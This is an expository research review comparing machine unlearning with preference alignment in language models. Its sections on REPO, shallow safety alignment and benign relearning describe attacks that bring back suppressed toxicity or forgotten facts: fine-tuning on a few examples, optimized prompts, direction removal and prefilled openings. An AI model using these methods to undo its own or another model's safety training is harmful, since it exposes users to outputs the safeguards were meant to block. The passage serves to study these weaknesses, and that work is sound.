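Yao and colleagues compared RLHF and unlearning using the same base model, source of harmful prompts, graphics card and tests, but much else differed. RLHF also had good answers to learn from, which should have helped it. But they ran RLHF with mostly default settings, while they chose separate loss weights for each model and task in unlearning. The last column also favors unlearning, because its ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, the dataset that supplied the retain loss for unlearning.

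The harmfulness measure doesn't distinguish a blank output from a good refusal. GA beat RLHF on this measure, but mostly by producing whitespace or nonsense. GA with irrelevant answers was about level with RLHF, since each figure comes from 200 prompts and the difference between 7% and 7.5% is one answer. The last row is the best case for unlearning, and it uses a preferred answer, "I can't assist it." With equal weights, the first two terms of its loss would be the small-β limit of IDK-DPO. Writing that one sentence takes almost no effort, so the argument that unlearning data is easy to collect still holds, but the claim that negative examples suffice does not.

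Yao and colleagues argue that blank outputs are a reasonable first aim for a developer with little money, because one harmful answer can lose more trust than many good answers earn. This argument is plausible for a model that would otherwise give harmful answers half the time, but it is less persuasive when the developer could get written refusals with the same resources.

The comparison behind the 2% figure leaves out DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later included DPO in its timings. On a safety dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, one pass of training took 186 minutes for PPO with its reward model, and 18 minutes each for DPO and the paper's version of GA. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from avoiding reinforcement learning, which DPO does while still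 using the preferred answers.

### How unlearning one bad answer changes alignment

Feng and colleagues asked how much each bad answer contributes. Let J(θ) be the alignment score, the average reward that a reward model gives to the model's answers. Let ℓ(θ) = log π_θ(y|x) be the GA loss on one bad answer, θ₀ the original weights, and ω the weight on unlearning this answer. The unlearned model is

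θ*(ω) = argmin over θ of [ ω·ℓ(θ) + λ·‖θ − θ₀‖² ]

where the second term penalizes distance from the original weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

ω·∇ℓ(θ*) + 2λ·(θ* − θ₀) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ω shows how the solution moves as the weight grows. With H for the Hessian of ℓ, its matrix of second derivatives,

∇ℓ(θ*) + (ω·H + 2λ·I)·dθ*/dω = 0

At ω = 0 the Hessian drops out, leaving dθ*/dω = −∇ℓ(θ₀)/(2λ). The chain rule then gives the change in alignment, which for λ = 1 is

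ΔJ ≈ −(ω/2)·∇J(θ₀)·∇ℓ(θ₀)

This is the effect of one small GA step of size ω/2. Unlearning the answer improves alignment if making the answer more likely would reduce the score. The inner product is the same kind of quantity as the gradient effect that Wang and colleagues used to compare GA with NPO, but it uses the alignment score instead of the loss on retained data.

Unlearning a bad answer can make alignment worse. For example, suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous question, each with its own logit, and we unlearn one of them, a set of vague instructions, with ω = 1.

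| Answer | Reward | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| detailed instructions | 0 | 60% | 66.3% |
| vague instructions | 2 | 10% | 5.2% |
| refusal | 10 | 30% | 28.5% |
| Average reward | | 3.20 | 2.96 |

The vague instructions have a below-average reward, but squeezing moves their probability to the detailed instructions. Even the refusal loses a little probability. The formula predicts a change of −0.22, close to the actual −0.24.

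Feng and colleagues looked for such cases in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using three datasets on harmfulness, helpfulness and false answers. Unlearning a single example barely changes a model, so they drew 150 groups of 32 negative examples each and compared how unlearning each group changed alignment, with ω = 1. Unlearning raised alignment for some groups and lowered it for others, and the size of the change varied widely.

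They trace the difference to individual tokens. They scored each token with a second reward model and counted it as low-reward if its score was below the dataset's average. On the safety data, unlearning groups with more than about 60% low-reward tokens mostly improved alignment, while unlearning the others mostly harmed it. GA lowers the probability of an entire rejected answer, even if most of its text is acceptable. This is a correlation across groups, so it doesn't rule out squeezing as another cause.

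### The convexity assumption

The proposition behind the formula assumes that H is positive semidefinite, which means that ℓ is convex. GA violates this assumption in a linear softmax model because its loss is the log-probability, which is a linear function minus a convex one and therefore concave. For example, with two answers and a logit gap of t, the log-probability is log σ(t), and its second derivative, −σ(t)·(1 − σ(t)), is always negative. The ordinary prediction loss is the negative of GA's loss, so it would satisfy the assumption in this model.

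The first-order result still holds because ω·H vanishes at ω = 0. It requires only a smooth loss and λ > 0. For larger weights, ω·H + 2λ·I must remain positive definite, which holds if ω is below 2λ/h, where −h is the most negative eigenvalue of H. With independent logits, h is at most one half, so for λ = 1 any ω below 4 satisfies this condition.

The margin can be far smaller in a language model. If the logits are linear functions of a feature vector of length 100, the bound on h for one token rises to 5,000, and the guarantee covers only weights below 0.0004. The formula may still predict the right sign at ω = 1, but the proof doesn't establish that it does. Feng and colleagues also rely on convexity in the algorithm they build on the formula, where they treat any point with zero gradient as the minimum.

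### Reweighting the negative examples

U2A (Unlearning to Align) chooses a weight for each negative example. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and an outer optimization picks them to maximize J after unlearning, with a penalty that favors using few examples. The algorithm starts with the 1,000 to 2,000 examples with the highest estimated gain, unlearns them, adds more, and adjusts the weights, for at most ten rounds.

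In theory, estimating the gain requires inverting a Hessian with billions of rows, but Feng and colleagues replace each example's Hessian with the identity matrix. With their settings, the matrix to invert is then three times the identity, so apart from the penalty, the method ranks examples by −∇J·∇ℓ. They treat the same Hessian as positive semidefinite in their first proposition and as approximately zero in a later theorem. They also call the penalty, a sum of square roots of the weights, strictly convex, but it is concave. Even so, choosing examples by estimated gain consistently beat choosing them at random.

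The table gives average rewards from a separate reward model (higher is better). SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and UltraFeedback is about helpfulness.

| Method | Llama 2, SafeRLHF | Llama 3.1, SafeRLHF | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −20.4 | −19.8 | −5.0 |
| Retrained | −18.2 | −17.9 | −3.3 |
| GA | −19.1 | −18.0 | −4.8 |
| GA with U2A | −16.0 | −7.6 | 1.1 |
| NPO | −20.0 | −18.0 | −4.6 |
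| NPO with U2A | −19.6 | −13.8 | −0.2 |
| PPO | −8.2 | −8.6 | −1.3 |
| DPO | −8.1 | −7.2 | −0.3 |

Reweighting helped in every case. It also moved GA well past the retrained model, which is a success for alignment but would count as a failure for unlearning in the strict sense. Compared with DPO, GA with U2A was far behind on Llama 2, slightly behind on Llama 3.1 with the safety data, and ahead on UltraFeedback. The lead on UltraFeedback is uncertain because, in comparisons corrected for answer length, GA with U2A won 24.8% of the time, while DPO won 25.3% in one of the paper's tables and 29.3% in another.

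These results depend on information about good answers as well as on negative examples. U2A uses J to decide which bad answers to unlearn. J comes from a reward model, and reward models are trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. The starting models were also unusual. For Llama, Feng and colleagues took chat models that Meta had already aligned and fine-tuned them on a mixture of good and bad answers, about two-thirds of them bad. Unlearning may therefore have partly uncovered good behavior the models already had. The researchers also chose the proportion of bad answers, and the share of these to unlearn, by trying 40 combinations on the safety data and scoring each on the alignment test set.

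The claim that U2A is faster than DPO is also weak. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1, one pass took 270 minutes for GA with U2A and 156 for DPO. Feng and colleagues conclude that U2A is faster by estimating that DPO would take 349 minutes if it had as many pairs as U2A had single answers. But each pair contains two answers, so the estimate assumes DPO processes twice as many answers as U2A.

Adding good answers to U2A's training improved results further. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1, using 60% of the available good answers instead of none raised the reward from 1.1 to 2.4 and the length-corrected win rate from 24.8% to 30.5%.

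### Erasing the representation of toxic text

GA, NPO and DPO all act on the probabilities of answers. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses preference pairs to change a model's internal features. Its method, REPO, uses 24,576 prompts, each with two continuations. The preferred continuation is the one the model would most likely write, and the rejected one is produced by steering the model towards toxicity.

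A small network, the discriminator, reads the features of each token at the model's last block and guesses whether the token comes from a toxic continuation. The discriminator trains to guess well, and the language model trains to make it fail:

L_REPO = α·L_retain − (1 − α)·L_disc

L_disc is the discriminator's classification loss. L_retain is the KL divergence from the original model on the nontoxic text, which stops the language model from fooling the discriminator by scrambling its features on all text. The logits are a linear function of the last block's features, so if the features after a toxic continuation match those after a nontoxic one, the next-token predictions match as well.

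Unlike GA, this objective has an endpoint. With an optimal discriminator and equal numbers of toxic and nontoxic tokens, L_disc equals log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of features. This divergence is a symmetric, bounded relative of KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets are identical, so the language model can do no better than make them identical. However, the real discriminator has only 16 hidden units and may miss differences that a larger one would find.

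On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced average toxicity from 0.51 to 0.19 on prompts designed to provoke it. Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) stayed at about 28. Training with only an ordinary prediction loss on the nontoxic text left toxicity at 0.45, so most of the effect came from the discriminator.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to bring the toxicity back in three ways. Relearning fine-tunes the model on ten toxic examples. The prompt attack searches for text to add to the prompt that makes the model's features resemble those of the original model. Direction removal subtracts the average change that unlearning made to the features. The table shows toxicity on the same kind of provoking prompts.

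| Model and attack | REPO | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, no attack | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Relearning | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Prompt attack | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Direction removal | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2B, no attack | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Relearning | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Prompt attack | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Direction removal | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

REPO's clearest advantage is against the prompt attack on GPT-2 Medium. Under direction removal on the same model, it did hardly better than DPO. NPO's stable scores on Gemma 2B are weak evidence of robustness, because NPO had barely reduced toxicity from the original 0.49. All the models tested are small and have no alignment training, and a single automated classifier judged the toxicity.

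It is still unclear whether REPO removes anything. The discriminator is applied only to the last block, so earlier layers could still distinguish toxic text without affecting the loss. Successful erasure may also have a drawback, since a model that can't distinguish toxic text from ordinary text would be poor at moderating comments or detecting abusive users.

### What negative examples can specify

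A set of rejected answers shows a model what not to say. Combined with a retain loss on ordinary prompts, it can also teach the model which kinds of prompt to treat differently, as the results on new harmful questions show. But a set of harmful answers doesn't indicate whether a helpful refusal is better than a blank or an irrelevant sentence, because it contains none of them. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* likewise attributes nonsensical and inconsistent outputs to relying on negative feedback alone.

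What replaces the harmful answers depends on the reference model. Suppose two models are trained on the same negative examples, and each initially answers a dangerous question harmfully half the time. The first gives irrelevant text 49.5% of the time and refuses 0.5% of the time, while the second gives irrelevant text 5% of the time and refuses 45% of the time. If training removes the harmful answers completely and rescales the remaining probabilities, the first model refuses 1% of the time and the second 90%. The KL-penalized optimum approaches this result as the penalty for a harmful answer becomes very large compared with β.

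This may be why negative-only training looks better on models that already behave fairly well, such as the instruction-following model in the D2O experiments, than on OPT, which had no alignment training. PMPO makes this dependence on the model's existing behavior explicit through its KL penalty. A model that doesn't already behave well needs another source of information about good behavior. Yao and colleagues use borrowed sentences or a fixed refusal, U2A uses a reward model, and REPO uses nontoxic continuations. A fixed refusal is by far the easiest of these to obtain, and it is enough to block a category of questions, but it can't teach a model to answer them well.

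## Whether unlearned models behave like aligned ones

Aligned models often keep the abilities that training has taught them not to use. If unlearning losses have the form of preference losses, one might expect unlearned models to keep the forgotten information in the same way. The argument has four steps:

1. Unlearning losses such as NPO and IDK-DPO share the form of preference losses.
2. The form of the loss, the training data and the starting model determine how training changes a model.
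3. Preference training mostly suppresses unwanted answers and leaves the model able to produce them.
4. So unlearning with these losses mostly suppresses too.

The shared form is exact for NPO and IDK-DPO, and it holds for GA and IDK fine-tuning in the limit of small β. But it isn't enough to conclude that unlearned models behave like aligned ones, because the data and the starting models would have to be alike too. In alignment, the rejected answers are usually ones the model might give, on many subjects. A forget set contains answers the model has memorized, often in repetitive wording.

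The shared form also doesn't determine how training goes. Wang and colleagues found that the negative term played different roles in NPO, DPO, PPO and GRPO, and sometimes at different stages of one run. The analogy with alignment therefore makes suppression plausible, but only tests on unlearned models can confirm it.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

The best evidence that preference training suppresses comes from studies of the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which do much of a language model's processing. Such a layer adds a weighted sum of vectors to the model's running state:

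MLP output = Σ m_i·v_i

Each v_i is a *value vector*, a part of the model's weights that makes certain tokens more likely. Its activation m_i depends on the text so far. Training can stop a model from writing a word by changing the value vectors that promote it, or by lowering their activations without changing the vectors.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined which of these DPO does. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, an already old model with 355 million parameters. They first fitted a linear classifier to the model's final-layer state to distinguish toxic comments from others, which it did with 94% accuracy. Then they picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to the classifier's direction, many of which promote swear words or insults.

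For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of nontoxic and toxic continuations, though training stopped improving after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic value vectors barely changed, but their activations dropped because small changes spread over the earlier layers moved the model's running state away from the region where those vectors become active. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it, and they could bring the toxicity back without retraining the model.

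Later work reached the same conclusion but explained it differently. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. Then, in each original model, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their average values after DPO and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced. The table shows toxicity scores.

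| Model version | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons replaced | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, all neurons in four groups replaced | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Original, activations edited by a rule | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

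The most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, for a net reduction.

The four groups contain the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, sorted by whether their value vectors point towards toxicity or away from it and whether their activations were positive or negative. Replacing these neurons' activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two, partly because the procedure copies only the changes that reduce toxicity.

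The last row is more relevant to unlearning. Yang and colleagues nudged activations up or down depending on whether each neuron's value vector pointed towards toxicity, without changing any weights. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, so a reduction as large as DPO's doesn't require removing anything from the weights.

This doesn't show that DPO removed nothing. In both studies, the value vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more with the originals, but a vector that rotates until the similarity is 0.99 has moved by 14% of its length. The tiny norm differences in the GPT-2 study suggest that the actual changes there were much smaller. Toxicity is also a manner of writing, whereas unlearning often targets single facts. Removing the fact that a writer works in a particular genre could disrupt a model far less than removing every insult.

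### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusals are a second way to study suppression. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

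To see how much those openings matter, they took the base models, which had received no safety training, and started each answer with a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has seen many refusals in ordinary text and can continue one once it has begun. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making the opening words of a refusal more likely and leaving the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. The aligned models that Qi and colleagues studied seem to have changed in this way. On pre-written harmful answers, the per-token KL divergence between these models and their base versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later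 on.

Training may not teach models to refuse once they have begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one.

The preference losses allow the same shortcut. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the gradient weight depends only on that sum. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-probabilities of the first three tokens of a long rejected answer each fall by 10 nats, while those of the other tokens don't change. The answer's log-ratio is then −30, and NPO's weight falls to about a tenth of its starting value for every token, including the unchanged ones. The same happens in DPO if the preferred answer's log-ratio is still zero.

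The loss allows this shortcut but doesn't force it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with staged training and measured how far each lowered the probability of 200 unsafe answers at each position. Total suppression was about three times as large with staged training in all three models. Over positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. So even standard DPO lowered probabilities well past the opening of the answers, and the depth of suppression depended on how developers organized the training. Deeper suppression is harder to get around, but how unlikely an answer has become doesn't show whether the model has lost the information.

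### What unlearning changes inside a model

Studies of the internals of unlearned models have produced findings similar to those for DPO. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that restoring an unlearned model's MLP activations in the middle and deeper layers to their original state brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. Restoring the attention states as well (attention moves information between positions in the text) raised the peak recovery score above 0.9 in both models tested. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it, which is close to what Lee and colleagues concluded about toxicity.

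This kind of test has a weakness, because the restored activations come from a model that can still produce the answer and may therefore contain part of it. Restoring every activation would bring back the original output regardless of how unlearning had changed the value vectors.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning in five languages. The states stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger change for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning mostly changes how the model turns its knowledge into output. This interpretation is reasonable, but early layers do much general language processing, so a retrained model might also match the original there.

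*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) is a broader study, covering six methods, three models and three benchmarks. Unlearning appeared to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords in the prompt, and emphasizing those keywords recovered much of the knowledge without changing the weights. Methods that went beyond this disruption tended to ruin the model's general performance. This evidence is stronger than a comparison of hidden states because the unlearned model itself produced the answers.

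### Relearning after harmless fine-tuning

If a model has really lost a fact, training it on something else shouldn't bring the fact back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They used GA, NPO or SCRUB (which is outside the preference family) to make a Llama-2-7B chat model forget 10 of the 200 authors in TOFU. They then fine-tuned the model on data without the forgotten answers and checked whether it could again give the authors' full names.

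One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what awards they had won. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded like the forgotten questions. The equivalent for Montenegro would be to remove her genre and then fine-tune either on her other details or on other novelists' genres.

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on facts about the same people was not the better way to restore the forgotten names. The table shows how many names came back in one set of runs, along with a control in which the retrained model received the same fine-tuning.

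| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned, same authors | Unlearned, same wording | Retrained, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The retrained control model never produced a forgotten name, so the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, even indirectly. The unlearned model must still have had the answers after unlearning.

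For all three methods, recovery of the names depended more on the wording of the fine-tuning questions than on their topic. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than GA and NPO, but fine-tuning on questions with the same wording could restore them completely. After 50 steps of unlearning with GA, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, while fine-tuning on questions with the same wording recovered them in a few updates.

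In earlier work with BLUR, a benchmark that sorts fine-tuning texts by how closely they relate to the forgotten subject, training on closer texts seemed to recover more of the forgotten knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that the texts differed in length, so models trained on some of them got more updates. With equal numbers of updates, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless Latin filler raised scores about as much as passages about Harry. This result is less convincing than the one on names, because the score measured word overlap with the original answers, which can rise when a damaged model starts writing proper sentences again.

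Wording seems to have this effect because unlearning suppresses the stock phrases in an answer more than the fact it contains. One of the answers to be forgotten is that the full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City on a certain date is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Yoon and colleagues measured the prediction loss on the name separately from the loss on the stock phrases around it, and found that the loss on the stock phrases rose much faster during unlearning. When they supplied the stock phrases and left only the name to fill in, models unlearned in the usual way still got about 90% of the names right.

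The gradients suggest an explanation. The name questions all share stock phrases, so their updates add up on those phrases, which lose probability first. Because GA's gradient is largest on tokens that are already unlikely, GA then concentrates on the phrases and barely changes the probability of the names. NPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same W, so the imbalance remains. Once the phrases have lost enough probability, W shrinks, which weakens the updates to the names as well.

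The closest parallel between unlearned and aligned models is that training can block the usual opening of an answer and leave the rest available. Safety training can do this to harmful answers, and unlearning on TOFU did it to authors' names by blocking the usual way of introducing them. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the introduction, and the model then produces the forgotten name.

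Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the data. They had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways and then ran GA as before. After 50 steps, the same-wording questions no longer brought the names back. With the stock phrases supplied, the model gave 30% of the names at step 25 and none later. Performance on the retained authors was also better, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16, because the model needed fewer steps to forget.

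GA has the same form in both runs, so the difference in how well the forgetting lasted came from the data. But this doesn't show that the rephrased version removed the names, because the fine-tuning questions kept their original wording, and questions closer to the new phrasings might have been a harder test.

### Refusal training compared with GA and NPO

Yoon and colleagues also ran the same test on IDK fine-tuning and IDK-DPO, which they call "safety training" to distinguish them from unlearning. Both were quicker than GA or NPO to stop the model from giving the names. But within a few steps of fine-tuning on other authors' names, the model again gave nearly all the names it had stopped giving. Models trained with GA or NPO also relearned names, but consistently fewer.

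The losses give a reason to expect this. IDK fine-tuning leaves the odds between real answers unchanged, and IDK-DPO training can nearly stop while the forgotten answer is still fairly likely. The fine-tuning questions then teach the model to answer name questions with names, which directly reverses the refusal. After GA or NPO, the model must recover more than its willingness to answer.

Whether unlearned models behave like aligned ones therefore depends on the loss. In this test, forgetting under IDK-DPO was about as shallow as studies of safety training would suggest, while NPO's results were closer to GA's. Leaving out the preferred answer, as NPO does, made a large difference, which suggests that the shared form alone doesn't determine how deep forgetting goes.

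Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap to unlearning removing the influence of the data, while safety training only teaches refusal. Their explanation overstates what GA and NPO remove, since both left most of the names recoverable in the main experiment. Unlearned and safety-trained models seem to differ in how thoroughly they suppress information.

### SCRUB and RMU as counterexamples

The strongest objection to the four-step argument is that methods with no preference loss also leave information behind, so the shared form can't be the whole cause.

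SCRUB is one candidate. It keeps the original model as a teacher and alternates between two kinds of step. On the retain set it trains the model to match the teacher, and on the forget set it trains the model to diverge from it by minimizing

L(θ) = −E_forget[ KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ) ]

On memorized text, SCRUB's forgetting step soon becomes nearly the same as GA, even though its loss was designed for unlearning and contains no preferences or log-ratio weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit gives a downward push of π_ref − π_θ, compared with 1 − π_θ for GA on a forget-set token. If the teacher has memorized a token and gives it 98% probability, and the current model's probability has fallen to 10%, SCRUB pushes with strength 0.88 and GA with 0.90. The two differ mainly at the start, when the current model agrees with the teacher and SCRUB's push is zero. GA is the small-β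 limit of NPO, so SCRUB's failure is weak evidence that the shared form is not to blame.

RMU is a better counterexample because its forgetting term contains no answer probabilities. It trains the model's hidden state on forget text towards a fixed direction, scaled by a coefficient c. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that a larger c lowers accuracy on the forgotten subject faster but also does more damage to general knowledge. With a large enough c, the hidden states on forget text align almost perfectly with the chosen direction.

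Yet this forgetting is reversible too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which slight further training on retained data raised an RMU model's accuracy on forgotten questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. A preference loss can't be responsible for that, because RMU doesn't use one. The four-step argument's conclusion about NPO may still be true, but something more general than the shared form has to explain why so many methods leave information behind.

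### Small changes to the weights

A simpler explanation is that any short fine-tuning run leaves most of a model's weights nearly unchanged, so it can't remove much of what the model has learned. This would apply to DPO, NPO, SCRUB and RMU. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which treats unlearning as one kind of safety training, cites earlier work concluding that fine-tuning in general only minimally alters the mechanisms a model learned in pretraining.

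TOFU shows that this can't be quite right. A short fine-tuning run was enough to put thousands of answers into the model, so a change of similar size should be enough to remove some of them. The retrained model also comes from such a run, so its weights are presumably close to the original's, yet it never recovered a forgotten name. Since the retrained and unlearned models have both changed little, the difference between them must come from which small changes were made.

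The explanation is more plausible for knowledge from pretraining. Many pretraining texts mention Harry Potter, and a brief training run on a few trivia questions is unlikely to affect everything a model learned from those texts.

A better general explanation is that training takes the easiest way to lower the loss. Making one refusal more likely, disrupting a stock phrase or weakening the focus on a keyword lowers the loss on many examples at once, whereas removing 200 facts takes 200 separate changes. This would also explain the RMU results if moving the hidden states is easier than erasing what later layers could do with them. It predicts that varied wording should make unlearning last longer, as Yoon and colleagues found, because no single phrase then covers all the examples.

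The form of the loss still matters in this account. A preferred refusal gives training an especially easy way to lower the loss, and a fading weight lets training stop once it has done so. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the KL penalty in preference training is why DPO's weight changes are so small and widely spread. They contrast this with a study of ordinary fine-tuning, without such a penalty, in which the changes were concentrated in the late layers. Their suggestion is hard to judge because the KL penalty limits changes in a model's outputs, not its weights, and none of these studies trained the same model with and without it.

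### Whether the tests can detect removal

All of this relies on tests that may be misleading. Feng and colleagues (not the group behind U2A) argue that current evaluations can make unlearning look worse or better than it is.

Their first concern is that a model can learn from a test what it is supposed to have forgotten. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had no prior knowledge of these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. TOFU contains patterns that help with guessing. For instance, an author born in Kuwait City is likely to have an Arabic name. Some of the gain may also come from practice with the format. An unlearned model could therefore improve on such questions after further training even if it had retained nothing.

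Prompts can cause the same problem. Feng and colleagues optimized a prompt that raised a Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though the model had not undergone unlearning. So if a similar prompt improves an unlearned model's score, that doesn't prove the model has hidden knowledge.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the relearning study on TOFU. The study required the model to give the exact full name, which is much harder to guess than one option out of four, and the retrained model scored zero after the same fine-tuning. The evidence on RMU has no such control, because nobody has a version of that model retrained without the dangerous material. But there was so little further training that it could hardly have taught the model the answers to a third of the questions from scratch.

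Feng and colleagues' second concern is that the result depends on the format of the test. One can score a multiple-choice question by the letter or by the answer text to which the model gives the highest probability. After further training, unlearned models recovered their original accuracy on WMDP when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the gap was especially clear for NPO.

The answer format can even reverse a comparison between methods. In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how often adding a short prompt was enough to get the right answer. When the model only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to write the answer out, RMU still lowered the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above that of the original model, which would suggest that NPO had made the information easier to get.

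Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit how much information a test can add and report results in several formats. A retrained control, where one exists, deals with added information more directly, because any improvement in the control must come from the test. Deployed models usually have no such control, so anyone who recovers an answer from one has to show that the test didn't supply it.
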